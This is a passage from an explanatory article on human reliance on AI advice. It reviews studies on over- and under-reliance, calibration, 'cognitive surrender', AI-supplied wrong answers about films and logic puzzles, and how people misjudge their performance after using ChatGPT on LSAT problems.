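Failures on the first ratio are under-reliance, and failures on the second are over-reliance. Researchers need both kinds of case, because an experiment with a deliberately wrong AI, like the one about films, can measure only how often people stick with their own answer.

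Emil, a colleague of Dina's, answers 100 claims twice, with these results:

| First answers | Claims | What Emil does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 35 | Keeps his answer | 35 |
| Emil wrong, AI right | 30 | Switches in 18 | 18 |
| Emil right, AI wrong | 20 | Holds firm in 8 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 15 | Keeps his answer | 0 |

Emil's relative AI reliance is 18/30, or 60%, and his relative self-reliance is 8/20, or 40%. He ends with 61 right answers, compared with 55 if he had worked alone and 65 for the AI alone. The advice helped him, but he would have done better by copying it every time.

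The two ratios are most informative together. Emil switched to the AI's answer in 60% of the cases where it was right and in 12 of the 20 cases (also 60%) where it was wrong. He was therefore no more likely to switch when the AI was right than when it was wrong, and would have done as well, on average, by switching at random 60% of the time.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applies the same two-step method to advice from language models. It divides the rate at which a person switches to right advice by the rate at which they switch to wrong advice. Emil's result is 1, which is what he would get on average by deciding at random whether to switch. A higher number would mean that he followed right advice more readily than wrong advice.

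Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios on 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Without explanations of the advice, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. This means people kept their own answer 70% of the time when the advice was right and 72% of the time when it was wrong. The researchers took the second ratio as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but people were hardly better at this than Emil and simply kept their own answers more often. When the system highlighted the words that had influenced it, people switched to its answer in 39% of cases where it was right and 31% where it was wrong, a small improvement.

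Other explanations have mostly raised one ratio while lowering the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people accepted more right advice when explanations included examples, but they also stuck with their own right answers less often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the explanations showed no sign of helping them tell right advice from wrong.

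### Sensible decisions that turn out badly

The two ratios measure a decision by its outcome. Suppose Emil has never seen a certain kind of claim but knows that the AI gets 90% of them right. He follows its advice, and this time it is wrong. That counts as over-reliance, even though he was right to follow the advice and should do so again next time.

The hotel study has this problem too. The AI was right about 86% of reviews overall, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right about only half of the ones people saw, and they didn't tell people how accurate it was. People got 55.5% right alone and 53.9% after seeing advice without explanations. They rarely switched to the AI's answer, which Schemmer and colleagues describe as severe under-reliance. But on these reviews, anyone who couldn't tell good advice from bad would have done best by ignoring the AI.

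The ratios also leave out cases where the person and the AI gave the same answer. Emil and the AI were both wrong about 15 claims, and the AI's agreement may well have made him more confident in his wrong answers.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that judging reliance by outcomes can lead to contradictory conclusions. When a person with an AI does worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have relied on it too little. But when researchers count the mistakes, they often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests too much reliance. The paper instead compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, knows how often the person and the AI are each right in such situations, and follows whichever is more likely to be right.

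Suppose Emil and the AI disagree about 50 claims, as above, and that he can see whether each claim is of a familiar kind.

| Claims they disagree about | AI right | Emil right |
|---|---|---|
| 30 unfamiliar claims | 24 | 6 |
| 20 familiar claims | 6 | 14 |

The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on unfamiliar claims and Emil on familiar ones. This gives 24 + 14 = 38 right answers, plus the 35 that both got right, for a total of 73. Guo and colleagues call this score the rational benchmark. Their rational baseline is the best score available without looking at individual cases. Here it is 65, from always following the AI. Emil's judgement can therefore add at most 8 right answers.

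The ideal decision-maker still makes 12 mistakes on these 50 claims. Six count as over-reliance and six as under-reliance under the two ratios, even though no better choice was available in any of the 12.

Guo and colleagues then split a real person's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. To separate the two, they calculate the best score someone could get while following the AI exactly as often as the person did. Emil followed it in 18 + 12 = 30 of the 50 disagreements. The ideal decision-maker also follows it in 30, so Emil has no reliance loss, and his whole shortfall of 73 − 61 = 12 right answers is discrimination loss. Someone who always copied the AI would have a reliance loss of 8 and no discrimination loss. Emil needs to learn that the AI is weak on familiar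 claims, and telling him to trust it a bit less would not help.

Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which the AI was about as accurate as the people it advised. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations didn't help because people over-relied on the AI. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little, and nearly all of their shortfall was discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan, in which people judged hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at the task. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the human answers, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI together doing better than the AI alone.

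This method is hard to apply when every case is a different piece of text, because a researcher has to know how often the AI is right in each kind of situation, and no situation repeats. Guo and colleagues deal with this by calculating an upper and a lower limit for the ideal score. Another difficulty is that their ideal decision-maker knows things that a new user can't. If nobody has told Emil that the AI is weak on familiar claims, he may decide sensibly given what he knows and still have a large discrimination loss.

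### Relying too little out of self-confidence

Dina rejected good advice because she overrated herself. The best-known evidence that real people do this comes from He, Kuiper and Gadiraju's *Knowing About Knowing* (2023). The researchers used the two-step method to give 249 people logical reasoning problems with four options each, and set the AI to be right on four of every six problems. After each set of six, people guessed how many of their final answers were right.

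On the first six problems, 101 people overestimated their score. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 32% of the time, compared with 53% among people who guessed their score correctly. The overestimators got 45% of the problems right, compared with 61% for those who guessed correctly. They would have got 67% right if they had copied the AI every time.

Gaole He and colleagues concluded that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI. This is plausible, but their data would look much the same if it were false. Suppose two people each guess that they got four problems right. One took the AI's good advice and scored four, so her guess was accurate. The other rejected it and scored two, so he overestimated himself by two. Both had the same opinion of their work, and he overestimated himself only because he rejected the advice. Because the researchers compared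 people's guesses with their scores on the same six problems, they could not tell whether overestimating themselves led people to reject advice or rejecting advice led them to overestimate themselves.

The overestimators also kept their own answer only 27% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. This is odd because people who trust themselves too much should keep their answers often. The figure comes from at most two problems per person, so it may not mean much, but it is consistent with the researchers having in effect selected this group for low scores.

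Confidence that people report before they see any advice is better evidence, because the advice can't have affected it. Among the puzzle-solvers studied by Cohen and colleagues, those who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch. Keeping that answer is under-reliance only if they were more confident than their results justify, since more confident people tend to be right more often. A study by He and colleagues found that correcting people's view of their own ability didn't reliably improve their use of advice.

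### Choosing advice and being handed it

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Clara Colombatto, Sean Rintel and Lev Tankelevitch also asked about confidence beforehand, but used a task closer to what people do with chatbots. Participants wrote plans for four events: a staff retreat, an office open day for job candidates, a camping trip and a dinner party. Before writing each plan, they rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7. The most complete plan for each event would win $10.

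GPT-4 had written the advice for each event in advance, and everyone received the same text. The researchers had deleted an important step from each one: invitations for the dinner party, transport for the camping trip and food for the retreat. People who read the advice critically might notice the missing step, unlike those who just pasted it in.

In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to ask for the AI's advice, and they asked for it on 81% of the events. People asked more often if they were more confident in the AI and less often if they were more confident in themselves. Among those who asked, people with more confidence in themselves also borrowed less of the AI's text. Of the plans written with advice, 53% were nearly the same as the AI's, scoring above 0.8 on a 0-to-1 measure of textual similarity.

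In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 146 people to receive advice on the second and third events and 154 to receive none. They also deleted two more steps from each text. In both studies, GPT-4 scored each plan by counting how many steps of a detailed model plan it contained and checking whether it included the deleted steps.

| | Asked for advice | Declined advice | Randomly given advice | Randomly given none |
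|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of the model plan included | 55.0% | 27.4% | 55.5% | 43.5% |
| Deleted steps included | 15.2% | 30.5% | 17.9% | 24.7% |

Advice made people's plans more complete overall, but it also made them more likely to leave out whatever the AI had left out. In the randomly assigned groups, which give the fairer estimate of both effects, people with advice included 12 points more of the model plan and 7 points fewer of the deleted steps. The gaps in the first study were about twice as large, probably in part because people who turn down help differ from people who ask for it.

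The two studies had different results on whether more confident people wrote better plans. In the first, among people who had asked for advice, those who were more confident in themselves wrote slightly less complete plans. In the second, more confident people wrote more complete plans, and having advice did not clearly change this relationship. The researchers call the relationship between confidence and plan quality calibration, but it is closer to sensitivity as the term is used here.

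Colombatto and colleagues conclude that deciding to rely on advice, rather than merely seeing it, makes people's confidence a worse guide to the quality of their work. Their other results suggest how this could happen. When people were free to choose, the unsure ones copied most of the AI's long and detailed text, so they got high scores for completeness. The self-confident ones used less of it and got lower scores. As a result, a person's confidence was no longer a good indicator of the quality of their plan. People who got advice they hadn't asked for copied it far less. Only 25% of their plans were nearly the same as the AI's, so more of each plan was their own work, which they were in a better position to judge.

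That account is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. In the first study, the difference between people who asked for advice and people who declined it was barely statistically significant. Among those who declined, the link between confidence and completeness could easily have been zero. The researchers didn't directly test whether the two studies differed on this point. With only four events per person, they could mostly compare different people, rather than the same person's good and bad plans.

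Having a choice also affected how confident people felt afterwards. In the first study, people who declined advice gained more self-confidence than people who took it, perhaps because managing alone encouraged them or because they wanted to justify their decision. In the second study, people who were not offered advice showed no such gain. Advice raised the self-confidence of those who had started out unsure, but on average people with and without advice ended up equally confident. Everyone planned the last event without AI, and earlier advice made no difference to how confident they were before starting it.

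### When the AI is usually better

The event planners produced somewhat less complete work because they trusted their own judgment over GPT-4's. This kind of mistake becomes more harmful as AI systems outperform people on more tasks.

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for general physicians with access to reference materials. On more ordinary emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) notes that the comparison left out the specialists who would normally handle the hard cases. The study was also a simulation and didn't show whether patients would do better,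 according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

With these success rates, a general physician who always kept her own diagnosis would lose 47 points on the hard cases and 33 on the ordinary ones, compared with Dina's 15. If her mistakes and the system's were unrelated, the system would be right and she would be wrong in about 53 of 100 hard cases, and the reverse would happen in about 6. The 6 is probably too high, since cases the system gets wrong are likely to be hard for her too. So she would need a very good reason to overrule the system.

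The system would still be wrong in 17 of those 100 cases, and a physician who could spot them would be valuable. But this gets harder as mistakes become rarer. Suppose she has doubts about 60% of an AI's wrong diagnoses and also about 10% of its right ones. Suppose too that she overrules it whenever she has doubts, and that her own diagnosis is always right when the AI's is wrong, which is generous. In 1,000 cases, the results would be:

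| AI's accuracy alone | Wrong diagnoses she corrects | Right diagnoses she spoils | Accuracy together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 150 of 250 | 75 of 750 | 82.5% |
| 83% | 102 of 170 | 83 of 830 | 84.9% |
| 98% | 12 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 89.4% |

She is equally good at judging the AI's answers in every row, but her effect ranges from a gain of 7.5 points with the weakest AI to a loss of 8.6 with the strongest. Her effect turns negative at an AI accuracy of about 86%, above which most of her doubts are false alarms.

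She would also have trouble learning this from experience. If the AI is right 98% of the time, there is a 36% chance that she will see no mistakes in her first 50 cases. She could easily conclude that it never makes any and stop looking for them. If she does catch one, she could easily remember it and think she is better at spotting mistakes than she is.

The doctor's doubts are still useful if she orders another test instead of overruling the AI. With the strongest AI, she would order 110 extra tests per 1,000 cases, and reliable tests would let her correct 12 wrong diagnoses without changing any correct ones. She has the best grounds for overruling the AI outright when she has information it lacks, for example that the blood sample came from a different patient.

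## Why people believe wrong AI answers

Most people ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, so unlike the doctor who knows about a mixed-up blood sample, they usually have no information of their own to check the reply against. They can look it up elsewhere, which takes time, or judge the reply by how it reads.

An answer can be fluent, meaning smooth and easy to follow. It can also be long, give reasons and sound certain. When a person gives the answer, these qualities are some evidence that it is right. Suppose a colleague knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. He gives a detailed answer to 80% of the questions he knows and bluffs in detail on 20% of the others. That makes 48 detailed answers that are right and 8 that are wrong, so his detailed answers are right 86% of the time. Now suppose a chatbot also gets 60 out of 100 right but writes a detailed answer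 to every question. Its detailed answers are right only 60% of the time, but someone who judges them as they would the colleague's will be 86% sure of each one.

People may also judge AI systems by what they know about human abilities. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, who argue that people form beliefs about language models much as they do about other people. We tend to assume, for example, that a friend who is fussy about grammar is also good at constructing sentences. Someone who has seen a chatbot write a faultless letter could likewise expect it to know which car appears in a film.

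Researchers often attribute people's belief in wrong AI answers to fluency. Because chatbots are nearly always fluent, fluency can better explain why people trust them in general than why people trust one answer more than another. Length and stated certainty vary more between answers, and their effects are easier to test.

### What the model's wording leaves out

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words, and researchers can use these probabilities to measure its confidence. On a multiple-choice question, a model might assign a probability of 46% to option C and less to each of the others. The user normally sees only the answer C and a paragraph supporting it.

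*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a model's confidence its responses convey to users. The researchers showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects, while GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words. For the trivia, the researchers measured the model's confidence by asking it whether its answer was true and recording the probability it gave to "true".

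In the first experiment, 122 people saw ordinary explanations. Their confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.59 for GPT-3.5, where 0.5 is chance. The model's own confidence had an AUC of 0.75 on the same questions. The pattern was similar for the other two models. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were not detectably better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

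People were also less well calibrated than the models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because they overestimated the answers' accuracy. In a UC Irvine announcement (2025), Steyvers calls the difference in calibration the "calibration gap" and the difference in sensitivity the "discrimination gap". The study also appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

The evidence for the discrimination gap is stronger than the evidence for overconfidence, because the choice of questions affected how overconfident people looked but doesn't explain why they had so little idea which answers were wrong. The researchers wanted questions from the whole range of model confidence, so they included many that the model was unsure about. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who expected it to be right 85% of the time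 would have been realistic about trivia in general but 22 percentage points overconfident in the experiment.

People probably believed wrong answers partly because of how the researchers obtained the explanations. They gave the model its own answer and told it to explain that answer. An explanation written this way will support a wrong answer as readily as a right one. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why chatbots might do something similar without being told to. Developers train them on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations. Also, once a model has written an answer, the most probable next words may be ones that fit it. The experiments didn't test either idea.

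Other kinds of explanation may work better. Koch cites a study by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations helped people judge their own knowledge better, and argues that this happens when people can see where the AI's reasoning differs from theirs. An explanation that only argues for the AI's answer gives them little to compare with their own reasoning.

### Longer and more certain answers

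In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues showed 179 other people explanations in which the models wrote that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer. Each level of confidence came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34. The shortest kind had about 9 words and gave only the answer and the stated confidence, without reasons.

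People were more confident in answers the model worded with more certainty, which is reasonable if the wording reflects how likely the answer is to be right. They were also more confident in answers with long explanations than short ones, and least confident in answers with none. But long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

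In this experiment, the wording did not reflect how confident the model was, because every answer could appear with any of the three wordings. GPT-3.5 could express doubt as easily as certainty. For example, one question was what two carts have in common just after one hits the other and sticks to it. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity, but when the researchers told it to be unsure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, although they were stuck together.

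To see what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, the researchers reanalyzed the ratings they had already collected, keeping only those where the person had happened to see the appropriate wording. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that.

| | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, matched wording |
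|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| AUC, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| AUC, PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| AUC, GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

(The calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and success, without squaring. Clara's would be 0.20 on this measure.)

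Matched wording made people better calibrated and more sensitive for all three models. The improvement is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.20 and the AUC 0.65, both still better than with ordinary explanations. Nobody used a chatbot that worked this way, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn over time to take its expressions of uncertainty seriously or to ignore them.

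People's decisions didn't improve, though. After rating each multiple-choice answer, they chose one themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the AI's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording helped them notice that an answer was doubtful, but most didn't know enough to find a better one. Noticing could help more outside the experiment, where a person with doubts can look the answer up or leave the question open.

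### Catching confidence from an AI

People who adopt an AI's answer also seem to adopt some of its confidence. In *As Confidence Aligns*, 270 people predicted whether various Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, based on facts such as age, education and occupation. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 more alone. The AI was an ordinary statistical classifier that showed its confidence in each prediction as a percentage. It was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was 80.4%, so it was almost perfectly calibrated overall. Participants were right about 64% of the time without the AI.

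When people used the AI as an adviser, their average confidence in their final decisions was only about 3 points away from the AI's average confidence, compared with about 8 points for their own first answers. The match was closer on questions where they ended up agreeing with the AI. This is consistent with people adopting the AI's confidence along with its answer, which is sensible when they copy a decision from a well-calibrated AI.

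More worryingly, people's average confidence in themselves moved about 0.4 standard deviations closer to the AI's average between the first stage and the middle stage. In the middle stage, they rated their own prediction before they saw the AI's, so the AI's confidence on that question couldn't have affected the rating. In the last stage, without the AI, their average self-confidence was still about 0.3 standard deviations closer than in the first stage. Whether people had used the AI as an adviser or only watched it make decisions made no detectable difference.

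Participants' accuracy hadn't changed, and in the middle stage 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so any movement towards the AI's confidence level took them further from their own success rate. At the start, more accurate participants were slightly more confident than less accurate ones (a correlation of 0.17), but this correlation had almost vanished in the later stages.

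The experiment had no group that worked without AI throughout. Most people started out less confident than the AI, so anything that raised their confidence, including familiarity after dozens of similar predictions, would have looked like movement towards the AI's level. The researchers point out that some people who had been more confident than the AI became less so, but regression to the mean could also explain that. Better evidence of the AI's influence is that the gap between its confidence and people's widened again slightly once it was gone, which growing familiarity wouldn't explain. Showing half the participants an AI with an average confidence of 60% would settle whether the AI caused the change. Koch writes that people who had worked with a "high-confidence AI" stayed more confident, but everyone in this experiment saw the same AI.

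Feedback appeared to protect people from shifting their self-confidence toward the AI's. Half of the participants learned after each prediction whether it was right. In the last stage, their self-confidence was no longer clearly closer to the AI's than it had been at the start.

People who pick up confidence from an AI don't necessarily believe the AI more. Among people who used the AI as an adviser, those with worse calibration were more likely to reject its right answers and less likely to accept its wrong ones. Most of them were overconfident, so they presumably trusted their own predictions too much. The AI may have made some people more sure of themselves, which would have made it harder for the AI to help them.

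### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people questions whose answers most of them could have checked. Their three preregistered experiments used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a question of this type, a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, the notebook costs $2 more than the pen, and the task is to find the price of the pen. Many people say 20 cents, but the correct answer is 10 cents, because with a 20-cent pen the notebook would cost $2.20 and the two together $2.40.

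In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each question. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. People were free to ignore GPT-4o.

| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% |
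| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

When the AI was set to be wrong, people opened the chat on 52.8% of the questions, and on those questions they gave its wrong answer 79.8% of the time. Counting the questions on which they never opened the chat, they gave its wrong answer about 42% of the time. Across all three experiments (1,372 participants in total), people who opened the chat and got a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time.

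Not everyone who gave a wrong AI's answer was misled by it, because many people give the tempting answer without any help. Accuracy was 14.3 points lower with a wrong AI available than without AI. People opened the chat on 52.8% of questions. If an unopened chat has no effect, the whole drop comes from those questions, where accuracy fell by about 27 points. So, as a rough estimate, out of 100 times that people consulted a wrong AI, they gave its answer about 80 times, but would probably have been wrong anyway in about 53 of those. The AI's net effect was to turn about 27 right answers into wrong ones.

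Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as someone might with a calculator. The distinction makes sense, but their experiments can't measure it directly. They count a case as surrender if a person follows a wrong answer, and as offloading if the person overrides a wrong answer and gets the question right. This measure counts people as surrendering even if they read the AI's explanation carefully and were persuaded by it. It also leaves out people who copy a right answer without reading it.

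Shaw and Nave also asked people at the end how confident they were in their answers overall. The average was 65.3% without AI and 77.0% with it. The AI was right about half the time, so people who had it got about 51% of the questions right and were about 26 points too confident, compared with about 20 points for people without it. Confidence among people with AI didn't clearly fall as the number of wrong AI answers rose, but they had no feedback, and a typical person would have read only about two wrong answers.

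An AI that was wrong half the time still made people slightly more accurate on average. If people had used and believed it just as readily whatever its accuracy, it would have helped them if it was right on more than about 36% of the questions. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and can be the best choice when the AI is the better judge.

In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per question. They got fewer questions right than people without a time limit, but there was no clear sign that they accepted wrong AI answers more readily. In both this experiment and the first, people who trusted AI more in general followed it more.

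The third experiment tested whether payment and feedback would make people more careful. Some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right. When they opened the chat and got a wrong answer, they rejected it 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants. They also accepted right answers slightly more often, so they hadn't just become suspicious of everything. Because the same participants got both payment and feedback, we can't tell which mattered. Their accuracy was also higher on the one question that everyone answered without AI, at 64% compared with 42%. On questions where the AI was wrong, the difference was somewhat smaller, at 46% compared with 31%. People seem to have thought harder in general, and to have put some of that effort into checking the AI.

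People in this experiment also rated their confidence after each question. They were about 82% confident when the AI was available, and practically as confident when it was set to be wrong as when it was set to be right.

### Wrong answers about films

In five film experiments with 3,132 people in total, Marcoccia and colleagues also used an AI that gave wrong answers, but on questions that people couldn't check by reasoning. Everyone could suspend judgement, so a person who accepted a wrong answer about Monica's car made two mistakes, believing the answer and passing up the chance to admit that they had no idea.

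In the first experiment, the AI answered live and failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the researchers repeated it with stored answers. People suspended judgement on 44% of the questions when they had no AI, and on 3% when AI was available.

The researchers had stored three answers to each question and showed one at random to anyone who asked. For Monica's car, the answers were the 2007 Fiat 500, an Alfa Romeo Giulia, and a 1960 Fiat 600 Multipla. Someone who saw all three would have known that something was wrong, but nothing about a single answer showed that the model might have given a different one a moment later. A web search is more likely to turn up sources that disagree.

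People seem to have copied nearly all of the stored answers. Of the 18, one was on the researchers' list of acceptable answers (the turtle in *Momo* is green) and one came close (the football team in *Bend It Like Beckham* wears white with blue trim, when it should be white and red). Someone who copied every answer would have got 6% to 11% right. Across the three experiments that measured correctness, unpaid people with AI got 7% to 11% right.

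People without AI did better partly because a sensible guess can answer some questions correctly. Green is a good guess for a turtle's colour, but two of the three stored answers were grey and yellow. The AI therefore filled gaps in people's knowledge with errors and also replaced answers they would have got right on their own.

In the last three experiments (Studies 2, 3 and 4), some people earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for suspending judgement. In Study 3, the researchers reminded people of the payment at every question and stopped asking for confidence ratings. They did the same in Study 4, but showed the AI's answer automatically, as search engines increasingly do, rather than on request.

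| | No AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, unpaid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended judgement, Study 2 | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Suspended judgement, Study 3 | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Suspended judgement, Study 4 | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Right answers, Study 2 | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Right answers, Study 3 | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Right answers, Study 4 | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

Payment made people use the AI less. When they could choose whether to see its answer, paid participants asked for it on about 4.9 of the six questions in Study 2, compared with 5.4 for unpaid participants, and on 4.5 in Study 3, compared with 5.3. Payment also raised the share of right answers among people with AI in all three experiments. In Study 4, people with AI always saw its answer, so the paid participants must have rejected it more often. The researchers don't know how they decided to reject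 it. Some may have trusted their own memory, and others looked the answer up.

But even when paid, people with AI suspended judgement far less often than unpaid people without it, and got fewer questions right. The researchers had predicted that having AI available would weaken the effect of payment on suspending judgement, but they found no clear evidence of this in any of the three experiments.

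Payment barely changed people's confidence in AI-assisted answers, which averaged 73.5 out of 100 with payment and 75.9 without. This may be the main reason payment didn't have a larger effect. Under this payment rule, people should answer whenever they think they are more likely to be right than wrong, and someone who is 73.5% sure can expect to gain about 5 cents per answer. But people were too confident, and paid people with AI in Study 2 lost about 6 cents per question, while those without AI lost about 1 cent. A small payment can make people think harder, but it doesn't give them any new information about a film they haven't seen.

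People suspended judgement less often in Study 2 than in the other experiments, even without AI or payment. The researchers suspect that having to rate their confidence encouraged people to guess. The 17% in Study 2 may therefore understate how often people would normally admit that they don't know, so the study may also understate the effect of the AI.

### When it is sensible to defer

Emil, the claims checker, was right to follow an AI that was usually correct, even when it turned out to be wrong. The same is true of a woman whose chatbot answers 95% of her questions correctly. If she accepts the answers she can't check, and is 95% sure of each, she is perfectly calibrated but still believes all the wrong ones.

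If she then does the same thing in the film experiment, she will get about 10% right and look very overconfident, even though only the questions have changed. How overconfident people look in such an experiment therefore depends heavily on how often the researchers arrange for the AI to be wrong. Shaw and Nave made it wrong about half the time, and Marcoccia and colleagues nearly always.

The models in the experiment were also weaker than current ones. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues put the same six questions to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three got Monica's vehicle wrong. ChatGPT-5.5 answered that she had a scooter, Gemini that she had no car of her own, and Claude that she had a different model of Toyota. But ChatGPT-5.5's other five answers were all on the researchers' own list of acceptable answers. Someone who copied all six would have got 83% right,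 far more than the 28% that people got right alone. The average confidence of 76, which looked far too high in the experiment, would have been slightly too low for that person.

These experiments show how a wrong answer affects people who see it, because randomly assigned groups answered the same questions with and without AI. Everyday use rarely allows such a clean comparison, and when people accept good advice there, an observer can't tell whether they checked it or just copied it. However, the experiments don't show how often people end up with false beliefs in everyday use.

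The 80% acceptance rate for wrong answers may not apply to everyday use, because it comes from errors that Shaw and Nave chose for being tempting. Some ordinary errors are easier to notice, such as a recipe that calls for a kilo of salt, and others are harder. People may also check less when a chatbot is rarely wrong. The everyday rate could plausibly be higher or lower than 80%, and it probably varies a lot between topics. This makes it unreliable to multiply the 80% by a chatbot's error rate, for example to estimate that people accept wrong answers on 4% of their questions when the chatbot is wrong on 5%.

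Sensible deference can explain why people's trust is high on average, but not why they were more confident in answers with longer explanations when length was unrelated to accuracy. They had presumably learned from human writing that longer explanations are more likely to be right, and had no chance in the experiment to find out otherwise.

It also doesn't fully explain the results on the reflection questions. Anyone who reads that the pen costs 20 cents can add the two prices and see that the total is wrong. People who accepted answers like this could have checked them, but either didn't try or made the same mistake as the AI. It may be reasonable not to check answers on an unpaid quiz. It is less reasonable to then be 77% confident, because people who choose not to check an answer can still say they are unsure of it.

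## How people judge their own performance after AI help

In the tasks about pricing the pen and naming Monica's car, researchers had arranged for the AI to be wrong at least half the time. Fernandes and colleagues instead ran two studies in which people used an unmodified ChatGPT-4o on LSAT problems, about two thirds of which it got right. *Computers in Human Behavior* later published the studies as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, and Koch considers them the most direct evidence on how people judge their results after AI help. The original study's result is more striking and more alarming, but the follow-up is better evidence because it had its own comparison group.

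### The original LSAT study

Each of the 246 participants saw a problem on the left of the screen and ChatGPT on the right. They could click a button to copy the problem, then paste it into the chat.

Participants using ChatGPT averaged 12.98 right out of 20, slightly less than ChatGPT alone (13.65 over 100 runs) and well above the 9.45 of the earlier sample without AI. Their average guess of their own score was 16.50, but nobody scored more than 16. The lack of higher scores is a little odd, because if each problem had been a separate try with a 65% chance of success, about ten people should have got 17 or more by luck. Probably ChatGPT failed on the same few problems nearly every time, and nobody corrected enough of its mistakes to get past 16.

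Before they saw any problems, participants expected on average to get 15.96 of the 20 right with ChatGPT, and they expected ChatGPT alone to get 16.54. Working through the problems raised the average guess of their own score by only half a point. Their final guesses seem to have come largely from their opinion of ChatGPT, which was too high, and only a little from how the problems had gone. In Jansen and colleagues' model, people without AI also rely on what they expected beforehand.

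Most participants did little that could have shown them whether their answers were right. Asked how they had used ChatGPT, 59% described relying on it heavily, typically by pasting in the problems and accepting the answers. About three quarters of the 11,944 messages participants sent were full or partial copies of the problems. Only 22% of participants described working out their own answer and using ChatGPT to check it. Someone who copies an answer without thinking about the problem has little basis for judging whether it is right, which fits the low AUC of 0.62.

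In the statistical model with skill, bias and noise, the bias was 0.45 for the ChatGPT users (95% range 0.32 to 0.60) and 0.23 for the earlier sample (0.21 to 0.25). If the two samples were comparable, ChatGPT would have roughly doubled people's bias.

### The follow-up study

The samples probably weren't comparable, since the bias without AI turned out much higher when Fernandes and colleagues recruited both groups themselves.

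| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 245 | 207 |
| Average score, out of 20 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Average guess | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimation | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Confidence in right answers | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 82.6 | 73.0 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Bias b (95% range) | 0.63 (0.45 to 0.85) | 0.75 (0.58 to 0.95) |
| Noise σ (95% range) | 1.13 (0.93 to 1.36) | 1.53 (1.18 to 1.96) |

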